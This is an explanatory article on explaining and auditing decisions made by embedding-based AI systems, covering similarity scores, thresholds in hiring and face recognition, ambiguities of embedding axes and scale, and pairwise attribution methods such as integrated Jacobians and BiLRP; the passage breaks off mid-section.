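# Explaining and auditing decisions made by embedding-based AI models

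## What is an embedding, and how does a system decide with one?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent an input, such as a sentence, a photograph of a face, a résumé or a product listing. Engineers call the model an encoder and the list a vector. Inputs with related content tend to get similar vectors, and computers can compare vectors very quickly, so embeddings are useful for finding a few items among many. Search engines, hiring software, face recognition systems and content filters all use them.

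Decisions based on embeddings are hard to explain. A recruiter who searched a database for "TIG welding licence" knew why a candidate turned up, because the phrase was in the profile. An embedding consists of numbers rather than phrases, and no single number has an agreed meaning, so anyone who wants the reasons for a decision has to work them out afterwards. Explainable AI is a field of research that develops methods for doing this.

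### From an input to a score

Most current encoders begin as general-purpose AI models. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's encoder. Software first breaks the text, image, audio or video into small units called tokens. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then turns each token into a vector that reflects the tokens around it. The encoder averages those vectors into one and converts the average into 3,072 numbers. A three-word query and a video clip both become vectors of the same length in the same space, so the system can compare them directly. Smaller encoders produce fewer numbers. Google's EmbeddingGemma, for example, produces 768. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup retrained EmbeddingGemma to match candidates to jobs.

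To compare two embeddings, a system usually multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. This is the dot product:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

The result is the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the vectors point the same way. Either number can serve as the similarity score.

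A made-up case with two numbers per embedding shows the arithmetic. A job advert has the embedding q = (0.6, 0.8). Résumé A has (0.8, 0.6) and résumé B has (1, 0). All three vectors have length one, so dot product and cosine agree:

- A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

If the system's threshold is 0.9, A passes and B fails. A lies about 16 degrees from the advert and B about 53. If B is stretched to (2, 0), its direction doesn't change, so its cosine stays at 0.6, but its dot product doubles to 1.2, which is higher than A's. Many systems, including ManpowerGroup's, scale every embedding to length one to prevent this.

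### How training brings related inputs together

Nobody tells an encoder where to put a welder's résumé. It gets there through contrastive training, which the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) describes as the widely accepted method for text. The same approach produced well-known image systems such as SimCLR and MoCo, and CLIP, which puts pictures and captions in one space, according to *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026). The procedure goes like this:

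1. Collect pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a job advert and the résumé of someone who did well in the application.
2. Take a batch of these pairs and run everything in it through the encoder.
3. Compare each advert with its own résumé (the positive) and with the other résumés in the batch (the negatives). Some developers add a "hard negative", a wrong answer that looks right.
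4. Adjust the encoder's internal weights so that the positive scores higher and the negatives score lower. Then take the next batch.

Yashwant and colleagues put the task as a question: "which resume in this batch is the match?" The quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, measures how badly the encoder does at it:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the positive's similarity score and each s⁻ is a negative's. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how much small score differences matter. Suppose A is the true match for the advert, B is the only negative, and τ is 0.1. The fraction in the brackets is then about 0.97 and the loss about 0.03, so training barely changes the encoder. If B were the true match, the loss would be about 3.6, and the next adjustment would move B toward the advert and A away from it. Training pushes negatives away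 most strongly when they score close to the positive.

So "related" means whatever the people who collected the pairs treated as related. ManpowerGroup took North American hiring records and counted a résumé as a match if the application progressed. Yashwant and colleagues concede that such labels are noisy, since they reflect no-shows and client preferences as well as skill. The loss has no term that separates skill from these other factors. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about the resulting scores. A high score might reflect shared meaning, a looser relatedness, relevance to a query, or just shared words, and no one can tell which from the number alone.

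### Ranking by similarity

The simplest way to use similarity scores is to sort by them. ManpowerGroup's system embeds every candidate's profile in advance. When a job order arrives, a language model rewrites it as a short structured text (role, skills, education and so on), the encoder embeds that text, and the database ranks the candidates by their similarity to it.

The system ranks candidates by keyword as well as by embedding similarity, because similarity search is poor at exact codes, such as the names of French machinery certificates. It merges the two lists by giving each candidate 1/(k + rank) points from each list, where k is a constant, commonly 60. Filters remove people who live too far away, aren't available or appear on a client's exclusion list. A candidate can therefore drop out for reasons unrelated to the embedding, and an explanation of the similarity score wouldn't cover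 them.

Ranking also makes each person's result depend on everyone else's score. If a résumé C with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) is added to the example, it scores a perfect 1 and A falls to second place, even though A's text hasn't changed.

Real scores are much closer together than 0.96 and 0.6. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated résumé screening with three encoders, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. Résumés from the same occupation as the job description scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from other occupations. With margins that small, a fairly trivial difference between two résumés could plausibly change their order.

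### Matching against a threshold

A ranking always has a top candidate, even when none of the candidates is a good match. If a system needs to be able to return "no match", its designers set a threshold, a score that a pair must exceed to count as a match.

Face recognition software turns each face image into an embedding, called a template, computes a similarity score for two templates, and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold that someone set beforehand (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*). It can be used for verification, such as when a security checkpoint compares a traveller's face with the image stored when that traveller enrolled, or for identification, which compares one face with a whole database.

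Operators usually choose the threshold based on how many false matches they can tolerate. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be fine at a checkpoint. But a system that checks passers-by against a watchlist of 2,000 faces makes 2,000 comparisons per person, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. With a false match rate of 1 in a million, that chance falls to 0.2%. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification for the same security.

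British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) covers a pilot of such a system at railway stations. The watchlists typically hold several hundred to a few thousand people, and cameras scan everyone who walks through a marked zone. When a face scores above the threshold for a match with someone on the list, the system shows both images to a trained operator or officer, who decides whether to approach the person.

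The system's operator chooses the threshold, often with few rules governing the choice. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, from July 2024, South Wales Police usually set theirs at 0.62, while tests by the National Physical Laboratory found more false positives at 0.58 and 0.56. No law or formal policy required a particular value at the time.

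A threshold is also meaningful only for the encoder it was chosen for. After ManpowerGroup retrained its encoder, the share of candidates scoring 60 or more on the company's match score, which combines similarity with keyword search, rose from 6.2% to 95.0%. The candidates had hardly become more suitable. The researchers had a separate language model rate each pairing of job and candidate for fit, without indicating which encoder had found the candidate, and the share rated above 60 out of 100 went from 88.1% to 88.6%. A firm that kept a cut-off of 60 through the change would have gone from rejecting nearly everyone to accepting nearly everyone. Edakoth and colleagues had the same problem with four commercial face algorithms, which all use different scales, so they compared them at equal false match rates.

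### Classification by a further model

Some decisions involve no second input to compare with. A moderation filter has a single text and must say whether it is acceptable. Here the embedding goes into another, usually much smaller, model that developers have trained on labelled examples. In its simplest form this classifier computes

p = σ(w · e + b)

where e is the embedding, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *SSAFE* (2026) uses exactly this formula to detect AI-generated images, and labels an image fake when p reaches 0.5. The weights can overturn any ordering that similarity would give. With w = (5, −5) and b = −2, résumé A gets 0.27 and résumé B gets 0.95, so the classifier rejects A and accepts B, though neither embedding has changed.

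Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built a filter of this type and uses it on government systems. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *LionGuard 2* how they used OpenAI's text encoder unchanged, which turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and trained a small network on top of it with 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. The network gives scores for six categories of harm and a separate overall verdict of safe or unsafe, which the developers tested with a cut-off of 0.5. The overall verdict and the category scores disagree on about 4% of examples, so there may be no way to say which rule some of these texts broke.

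A single task can involve more than one kind of decision. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), from TikTok, describes using similarity search alongside conventional classifiers to respond quickly to new harmful trends.

### What people want when they ask why

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's decision and is computed after training, without changing the model. One common form is attribution, which divides the model's output into credits for parts of the input. In the example, A's 0.96 splits into 0.48 from the first coordinate and 0.48 from the second, and all of B's 0.6 comes from the first. This split is exact, but the applicants wrote words, not coordinates, so a useful attribution has to trace the credit back through the encoder to the text. Opitz and colleagues stress that a similarity score arises from the interaction of both inputs, so credit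 belongs to pairs, such as a phrase in the advert and a phrase in the résumé, and methods designed for ordinary classifiers don't provide credit for pairs.

An audit is a documented examination of a system against stated criteria, by its owner or by an outsider. Auditors may use explanations, but they don't always need them. For example, Wilson and Caliskan put different names on otherwise identical résumés and compared how often each group was selected, without having to explain what the encoder had computed.

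Someone who asks for an explanation of a decision may be asking one of three questions, and it is easy to answer the wrong one. The first is how the system works in general. In the example, an encoder turns texts into vectors, and the system passes any résumé whose cosine similarity with the advert is at least 0.9. This explanation is the same for every applicant. B's owner probably wants to know why B failed, which requires B's score and an account of what in the two texts kept it low. Or B's owner may be asking whether the rejection was justified. That depends on whether they could do the job, whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold, and whether the employer may lawfully select people this way. Even a flawless explanation of B's 0.6 score would not settle these questions.

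Police terminology shows the same gap. In UK Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, an "alert" means only that a score exceeded the threshold. It becomes a "confirmed true alert" once staff engage with the person and determine that the face on the watchlist is theirs. This confirmation does not establish whether the person belonged on the watchlist.

### Who is involved

The encoder supplier builds the encoder, and the product developer builds the product around it. If one firm does both, "developer" is enough. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use. The user reads the output and acts on it, and the affected person is the one the decision is about.

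| Party | Job matching | Text moderation | Live face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder supplier | Google | OpenAI | Often an outside vendor |
| Product developer | ManpowerGroup | GovTech | Often the same vendor |
| Deployer | ManpowerGroup | A government body running a service | A police force |
| User | Recruiter | Nobody, where the filter blocks text automatically | Operator or officer |
| Affected person | Candidate | Writer of the text | Anyone who walks past the camera |

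These divisions limit what each party can find out or control. Tan and colleagues note that an update to OpenAI's encoder could force them to retrain and retest their filter. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) points out that police forces often buy face recognition from outside vendors, which restricts access to the model's internals and training data.

The user is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but stricter settings make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers judged 8.5% of the pairs from the loosest settings to be the same person, and 21% of those from the strictest. A high threshold lets through fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are close lookalikes. These figures may not carry over to police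 work. The researchers picked the most similar pairs at each setting, which would raise the error rate. But they used high-quality photographs and didn't tell the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, so an officer shown a blurry image labelled "match" could well do worse.

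## Why can the reasons for a decision not be read off an embedding?

The person reviewing a match usually sees two faces or two texts, and perhaps a score. The developer can also look at the embeddings, but several obstacles prevent them from picking out which of the 3,072 numbers were responsible. Some of these obstacles affect every system that compares embeddings, while others depend on how the developer trained the encoder.

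### Rotating the space changes the credits but not the scores

Take the résumé example again and rotate the whole space, replacing every vector (x, y) with (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Résumé A | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Résumé B | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| A's score | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 |
| B's score | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

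Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so every score stays the same. A still passes the threshold of 0.9 and B still fails. But the credit for A's score, which was evenly split, now goes entirely to the second coordinate, and the credit for B's score has moved from the first coordinate to the second. If the decision depends only on similarities, assigning credit to single coordinates is arbitrary.

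Shapley values, a more sophisticated way of dividing the credit, don't help. They come from game theory and divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. A dot product is a sum, so if a missing coordinate counts as zero, each coordinate's Shapley value is its own term. The values are 0.48 and 0.48 before the rotation, and 0 and 0.96 after it.

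Classifiers have the same problem. If the weights (5, −5) of the classifier in the earlier example rotate along with the embeddings, they become (7, −1), and B still gets 0.95. But the first coordinate's contribution to B's result changes from 5 to 5.6, and the second's from 0 to −0.6. A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time would be an exception, because its rules depend on the individual axes.

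Training doesn't determine the direction of an embedding's axes. The contrastive loss depends only on similarity scores, so rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change it. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) calls embeddings "under-specified" for this reason. As a result, a classifier trained on embeddings from one version of an encoder can't use embeddings from a retrained version, even if the two versions capture much the same similarities.

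The same freedom exists inside a transformer. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how applying one shared rotation to every weight matrix that reads from or writes to this stream does not change the function the model computes.

Separate training runs seem to produce vector spaces that are rotated relative to one another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on one copy's internal vectors and applied it to another's. The autoencoder reconstructed the other copy's vectors less accurately than guessing their average would. After a single rotation, it did almost as well as an autoencoder could on its own copy, and the rotations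 were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. These were internal vectors of small language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about large embedding models.

The axes may not be completely arbitrary. Adam, the most common training algorithm, gives each weight its own step size, which makes the axes different from other directions. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a test on a small matrix problem. With the same data and starting point, rotating the internal axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change the solution from ordinary gradient descent. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that special axes emerge in the residual stream in practice and cites Adam as the cause.

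But a special axis isn't necessarily meaningful, and similarity scores still don't depend on it. Engineers can rotate the finished embeddings without changing any decision, and some do this in practice. For example, the compression method in *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) randomly rotates text embeddings before storing each number in a few bits.

Another option is to choose better axes afterwards. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. Most coordinates of each embedding are then close to zero, the others are easier to interpret, and the cosine becomes a sum of shared meanings, one per axis. This could well be useful, but the analyst chose the axes, and a different criterion would divide the score differently.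 The method also normally rescales the data first, which can change the cosine.

### Some training methods leave the scale undecided

Rescaling is a bigger problem than rotation because it can change the scores. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, 0) and raises the cosine to 0.95. Stretching the second coordinate instead lowers it to 0.32. So if training doesn't determine the scale of each coordinate, the cosine is partly arbitrary.

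Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some recommender systems the cosine similarity between embeddings can change without changing the model's predictions. These systems give each customer and each item an embedding and predict interest from the dot product. If a customer has the embedding (3, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, 0), the predictions are 4 and 3. Tripling the films' first coordinate and dividing the customer's by three moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, 0) and the customer to (1, 1). The predictions are still 4 and 3, but the cosine between the films has risen from 0.71 to 0.95. A page of "similar films" based on cosine could therefore change even though the predictions hadn't.

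Whether training allows this depends on the penalty that developers add to discourage large numbers. Steck and colleagues compared two common versions:

- Joint penalty: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

X is the table of which customer consumed which item, the rows of XA are the customers' embeddings, and the rows of B are the items' embeddings. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stretching B's columns and shrinking A's to match leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, so the joint penalty doesn't determine the scale of the embeddings, while separate penalties do. However, models trained with the joint penalty have tended to predict new data better, which gives developers a reason to prefer it.

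In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a scaling that made the cosine between any two different items exactly zero without changing the predictions. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and three reasonable scalings gave very different similarities between items.

The proof covers only linear models of this kind. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but didn't demonstrate it. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity. If the loss is computed on vectors already scaled to length one, stretching a coordinate generally changes the loss. Bouhsine lists CLIP, the face recognition method ArcFace and the sentence-transformers family of text encoders as trained this way. Steck and colleagues had themselves proposed training on cosine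 similarity as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Both sides also agree that scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't solve the problem. One therefore has to know how the encoder was trained, not just that the system stores embeddings of length one. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) sorts 19 encoders on roughly this basis. Ten, including the widely used E5 and BGE models, had contrastive training for comparing texts. The other nine, including BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, did not, so Bouhsine's defence doesn't cover using cosine to compare vectors taken straight from them.

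Where the defence applies, it shows only that training constrains the scale. The score may still not measure what a recruiter cares about, and the rotation problem remains.

### A coordinate can mix several concepts

Even with fixed axes and a fixed scale, one number in an embedding could stand for several things. One way this can happen is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

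For example, an encoder might fit three properties into two numbers by putting welding at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and a driving licence at (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −0.5 could then mean French or a driving licence. A candidate with all three would get (0, 0), the same as a candidate with none. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

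For several years superposition was the leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was also a major reason for building sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the model's last layer from almost none to 99–100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata warns that this preliminary estimate depends on how weak an activation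 one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) soon found supporting evidence by examining what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In their samples at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it was active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promoted the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

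In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

The dispute isn't over. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The post doesn't test the 90% estimate, but it suggests that an explanation could be far too long to use even if every neuron in it made sense.

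None of this transfers directly to the coordinates of a final embedding. A neuron, in these studies, is a unit inside the network whose value has just passed through a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron's axis matters to the computation. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If the rotation above is applied first, (1, −1) becomes (1.4, −0.2), and the function turns that into (1.4, 0), which has length 1.4. Rotation preserves length, so no later rotation can make the two results equal. Computing a similarity score involves no such function, so the score does not depend on particular axes.

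Neurons and embedding coordinates are also in different parts of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector can change every coordinate. Many neurons and the attention layers add to the same stream, and an encoder like Google's then averages over tokens and converts the result into the embedding. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata thinks, tracing an embedding back to the neurons that contributed to it may be promising, even if the embedding's own coordinates remain unreadable.

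Each coordinate of an embedding could mix several concepts even without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the axes. If welding's direction were (0.8, 0.6) and French's were (−0.6, 0.8), each coordinate would contain some of both, even though two coordinates are enough to represent the two concepts separately.

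Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, measured how much information can be recovered by combining coordinates in GloVe and word2vec, two older sets of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word. The test used categories such as "city" from the dictionary database WordNet. For 159 of 171 categories in GloVe, a weighted sum of all the coordinates, with a cut-off, separated members from non-members. With random vectors, this worked for only 87. But no category had a weighted sum that gave exactly 1 for every member and 0 for every non-member. So much of the information is spread across the coordinates, and someone has to name a category before it can be extracted. Even then, finding "city" in an embedding wouldn't show that it affected a particular decision.

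### A score depends on the pair, and a rank on the pool

A résumé's embedding can't contain the reasons for its score, because the score also depends on the advert's embedding. If the first coordinate of the résumé's embedding rises by 0.1, its dot product with an advert at (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.06. With an advert at (0, 1), the same change adds nothing. Credit therefore has to go to pairs of features, as Opitz and colleagues argue.

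A candidate's rank depends on the other candidates. Résumé A fell to second place only because résumé C scored higher. In a system that combines rankings, as ManpowerGroup's does, adding a candidate can even reverse the order of two others who both rank above the new one.

Suppose Pat ranks first by similarity and fourth by keyword, while Quinn ranks second by similarity and third by keyword. With the usual constant of 60, Pat gets 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.03202 points and Quinn gets 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200, so Pat is ahead. Then another applicant joins who has a poor similarity score but ranks just above Pat by keyword. Pat drops to fifth by keyword and to 0.03178 points in total, and Quinn moves ahead. Pat's and Quinn's résumés and similarity scores have not changed. If the recruiter calls only one person, Quinn gets the call partly because the other applicant joined.

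A fixed threshold avoids this, since whether A's 0.96 exceeds 0.9 doesn't depend on the other applicants. The result still depends on the advert or, in face recognition, on which images are on the watchlist.

### One number covers topic, style, length and wording

Even if the axes had agreed meanings, with the first coordinate measuring skills and the second writing style, the score would not show how much each contributed. Résumé A, at (0.8, 0.6), would get 0.48 from skills and 0.48 from style. A résumé at (0.352, 0.936) would get 0.21 from skills and 0.75 from style. Both would score 0.96, so a recruiter who saw only the scores would treat the two candidates as equally good and could not work out how they differed.

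Length can also affect the score, because many encoders average over the text. For example, one line of a résumé might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), a perfect match for the advert, while every line about other work has (1, 0). With only the matching line, the cosine is 1. Adding one line about other work lowers it to 0.89, and adding a second lowers it to 0.81, even though the applicant's relevant experience hasn't changed. Real encoders let the lines influence each other before averaging, so the effect won't be this regular.

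The cosine similarity between two embeddings can depend on word form and frequency as well as meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) includes a statistical analysis of 2,710 pairs in which a word had the same meaning both times. The cosine was about 0.056 higher when both uses had the same word form, and it fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled.

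These numbers are small, but so are the margins that Wilson and Caliskan measured in résumé screening. They used different encoders and compared whole documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The effect of a single word would probably shrink in a long text.

Some researchers have tried to split the total score into its parts. Opitz and colleagues describe an encoder trained to keep different aspects of meaning in separate blocks of the embedding. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a score of 0.76, and the blocks show that the shared concepts raised the score while the difference in number lowered it. Researchers had to choose these aspects before training the encoder to separate them. An ordinary encoder gives the user only the total score.

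## Which parts of the two inputs produced a similarity score?

Explanation methods for similarity scores assign credit to pieces of the inputs, such as words in a text or patches of an image, because credit assigned to single coordinates is arbitrary. Methods made for classifiers can't be applied directly, since they are designed for models with one input and a similarity score is computed from two.

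### Why one text at a time isn't enough

Suppose an encoder knows only two words and embeds a text by adding up the vectors of its words. "Welder" has the vector (1, 0) and "fabricator" has (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of each word with itself is 1, and the dot product of one with the other is 0.5. These numbers form an interaction matrix:

M = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

A résumé containing both "welder" and "fabricator" is a = (1, 1), and an advert containing only "welder" is b = (1, 0). The similarity score is the sum of aᵢMᵢⱼbⱼ over all pairs of words, which is 1.5. Matching "welder" with "welder" contributes 1, and matching "fabricator" with "welder" contributes 0.5.

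If the advert asked for a fabricator instead, the score would still be 1.5, but "fabricator" in the résumé would get a credit of 1 and "welder" 0.5. The credit for each word in the résumé therefore depends on the advert.

One could hold the advert fixed and apply an ordinary one-input method to the résumé. This gives the correct total for each résumé word but doesn't show how that total is divided among the advert's words. If both texts contain both words, the score is 3 and each résumé word gets 1.5. A cruder encoder that gives the two words the same vector, of length 0.87, produces the same score and the same totals. Only the contributions of the four word pairs differ. They are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 with the first encoder, and 0.75 each with the cruder one.

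First-order attribution gives credit to single features, and second-order attribution gives credit to pairs of features. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on CLIP, which compares images with captions. They combined four pictures into one image and checked whether each method tied the objects named in the caption to the right pictures. Grad-ECLIP, a leading first-order method, scored 0.68 with one named object but only 0.28 with four, where random credit would score 0.25. Their own second-order method scored 0.83 with one object and 0.85 with four.

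Attributing the score to pairs of words also avoids the rotation problem. M consists of dot products between word vectors, and rotating the space doesn't change them.

### Integrated Jacobians

The interaction matrix has to be computed separately for each pair of inputs in real encoders, because they aren't simple sums. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) derives a way to do this for systems that apply the same encoder to both texts.

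The two-input method builds on integrated gradients, which handles one input by comparing it with an uninformative reference, such as a blank text. Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the input in small steps, averages the model's sensitivity along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance travelled. It uses an average because the sensitivity can change along the way. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18, which is twice the true change of 9 between x = 0 and x = 3. The average slope over that range is 3, which gives the correct change, 3 × 3 = 9.

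With two inputs, a and b, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference for each input, r_a and r_b. Möller and colleagues used rows of padding tokens, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long.

2. Write down a difference with four terms, where f is the similarity score:

   f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

This is how much the résumé's content adds to the score when the advert is present, minus how much it adds when the advert is blank.

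3. Rewrite the difference as a double integral. The change in a function between two points is the integral of its slope, and applying this once for each input gives

   ∫∫ ∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ, summed over i and j

   where x runs from r_a to a and y runs from r_b to b.

4. Split the double integral. The score is a dot product, f(x, y) = Σₖ eₖ(x)eₖ(y), where eₖ is the k-th number in the embedding. One factor depends only on x and the other only on y, so the double integral becomes a product of two line integrals for each k. Along a straight line from the reference to the input, the first one requires

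   (J_a)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂eₖ(x(α)) / ∂xᵢ dα, where x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a)

A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number. J_a is the integrated Jacobian for one input, and J_b is the integrated Jacobian for the other.

5. Combine them into a matrix with one entry for each pair of features:

   Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ

To see why the entries add up, take one embedding coordinate k. Multiplying each (J_a)ₖᵢ by (a − r_a)ᵢ and summing over i gives eₖ(a) − eₖ(r_a), the full change in that coordinate between the blank and the résumé. The same holds for the advert. The whole matrix therefore sums to

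(e(a) − e(r_a)) · (e(b) − e(r_b))

and multiplying this out gives back the four terms from step 2. If the references have zero embeddings, three of the terms vanish and the entries sum to the score.

In the two-word example, the encoder is linear, so its sensitivity is the same everywhere and J_aᵀJ_b is M. With (0, 0) as the reference, A = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]], whose entries sum to 1.5. In a transformer, each token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so Möller and colleagues add up the entries belonging to each pair of tokens. For one of their sentence pairs, which has a score of 0.82, the table links "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee".

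Computers approximate the integrals with a finite number of steps, and some layers need far more steps than others. For the best model tested, 50 steps were enough to assign credit to the token vectors at layer 9 with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and errors for the earliest layers hadn't started to converge after 2,500. People therefore often assign credit at a later layer. But at that layer, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from the surrounding words, so credit given to "good" may partly belong to its neighbours.

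### The exact version explains an altered model

No ordinary text is guaranteed to have a zero embedding, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, which puts the reference at zero. A zero vector has no direction, so they also replace cosine similarity with the dot product. Both changes alter the scores, and the encoder needs further training to adapt.

They call the loss in quality modest. When embeddings were compared by cosine, their best model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, where 100 is perfect. But the exact attributions divide up the dot product, and on that measure the adjusted model scored 82.6, five points below the original model's cosine score. An auditor also usually wants to know about the system that rejected someone, and an exact explanation of an adjusted copy may not be accurate for the original.

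The approximate version does not change the encoder. Apart from numerical error, its entries still sum to the four-term difference, but this is close to the score only if the three terms with references are close to zero or cancel out. Suppose an advert and a résumé have a cosine similarity of 0.80, and score 0.30 and 0.25 against a blank text. If the blank text is the reference for both inputs, its cosine with itself is 1, and the entries sum to 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This gap is easy to measure because it takes only three more similarity scores. Opitz and colleagues report that the approximate attributions correlate well enough with the exact ones.

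*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extended the approximate version to systems with two different encoders, using a black image and a row of padding tokens as the references. It assigns a credit to every combination of a caption token and an image patch. Because credits add, one can sum the entries for a phrase to get a heatmap over the image, or sum those for an image region to see which words it supports.

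### BiLRP reaches the same kind of matrix by another route

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from a model's output and passes credit backwards. Each unit divides its credit among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until the credit reaches the input. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this to similarity scores under the name BiLRP. The method runs LRP separately for every embedding coordinate of both inputs, multiplies the credits pairwise, and adds up the results:

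BiLRP = Σₘ LRP(eₘ, a) ⊗ LRP(eₘ, b)

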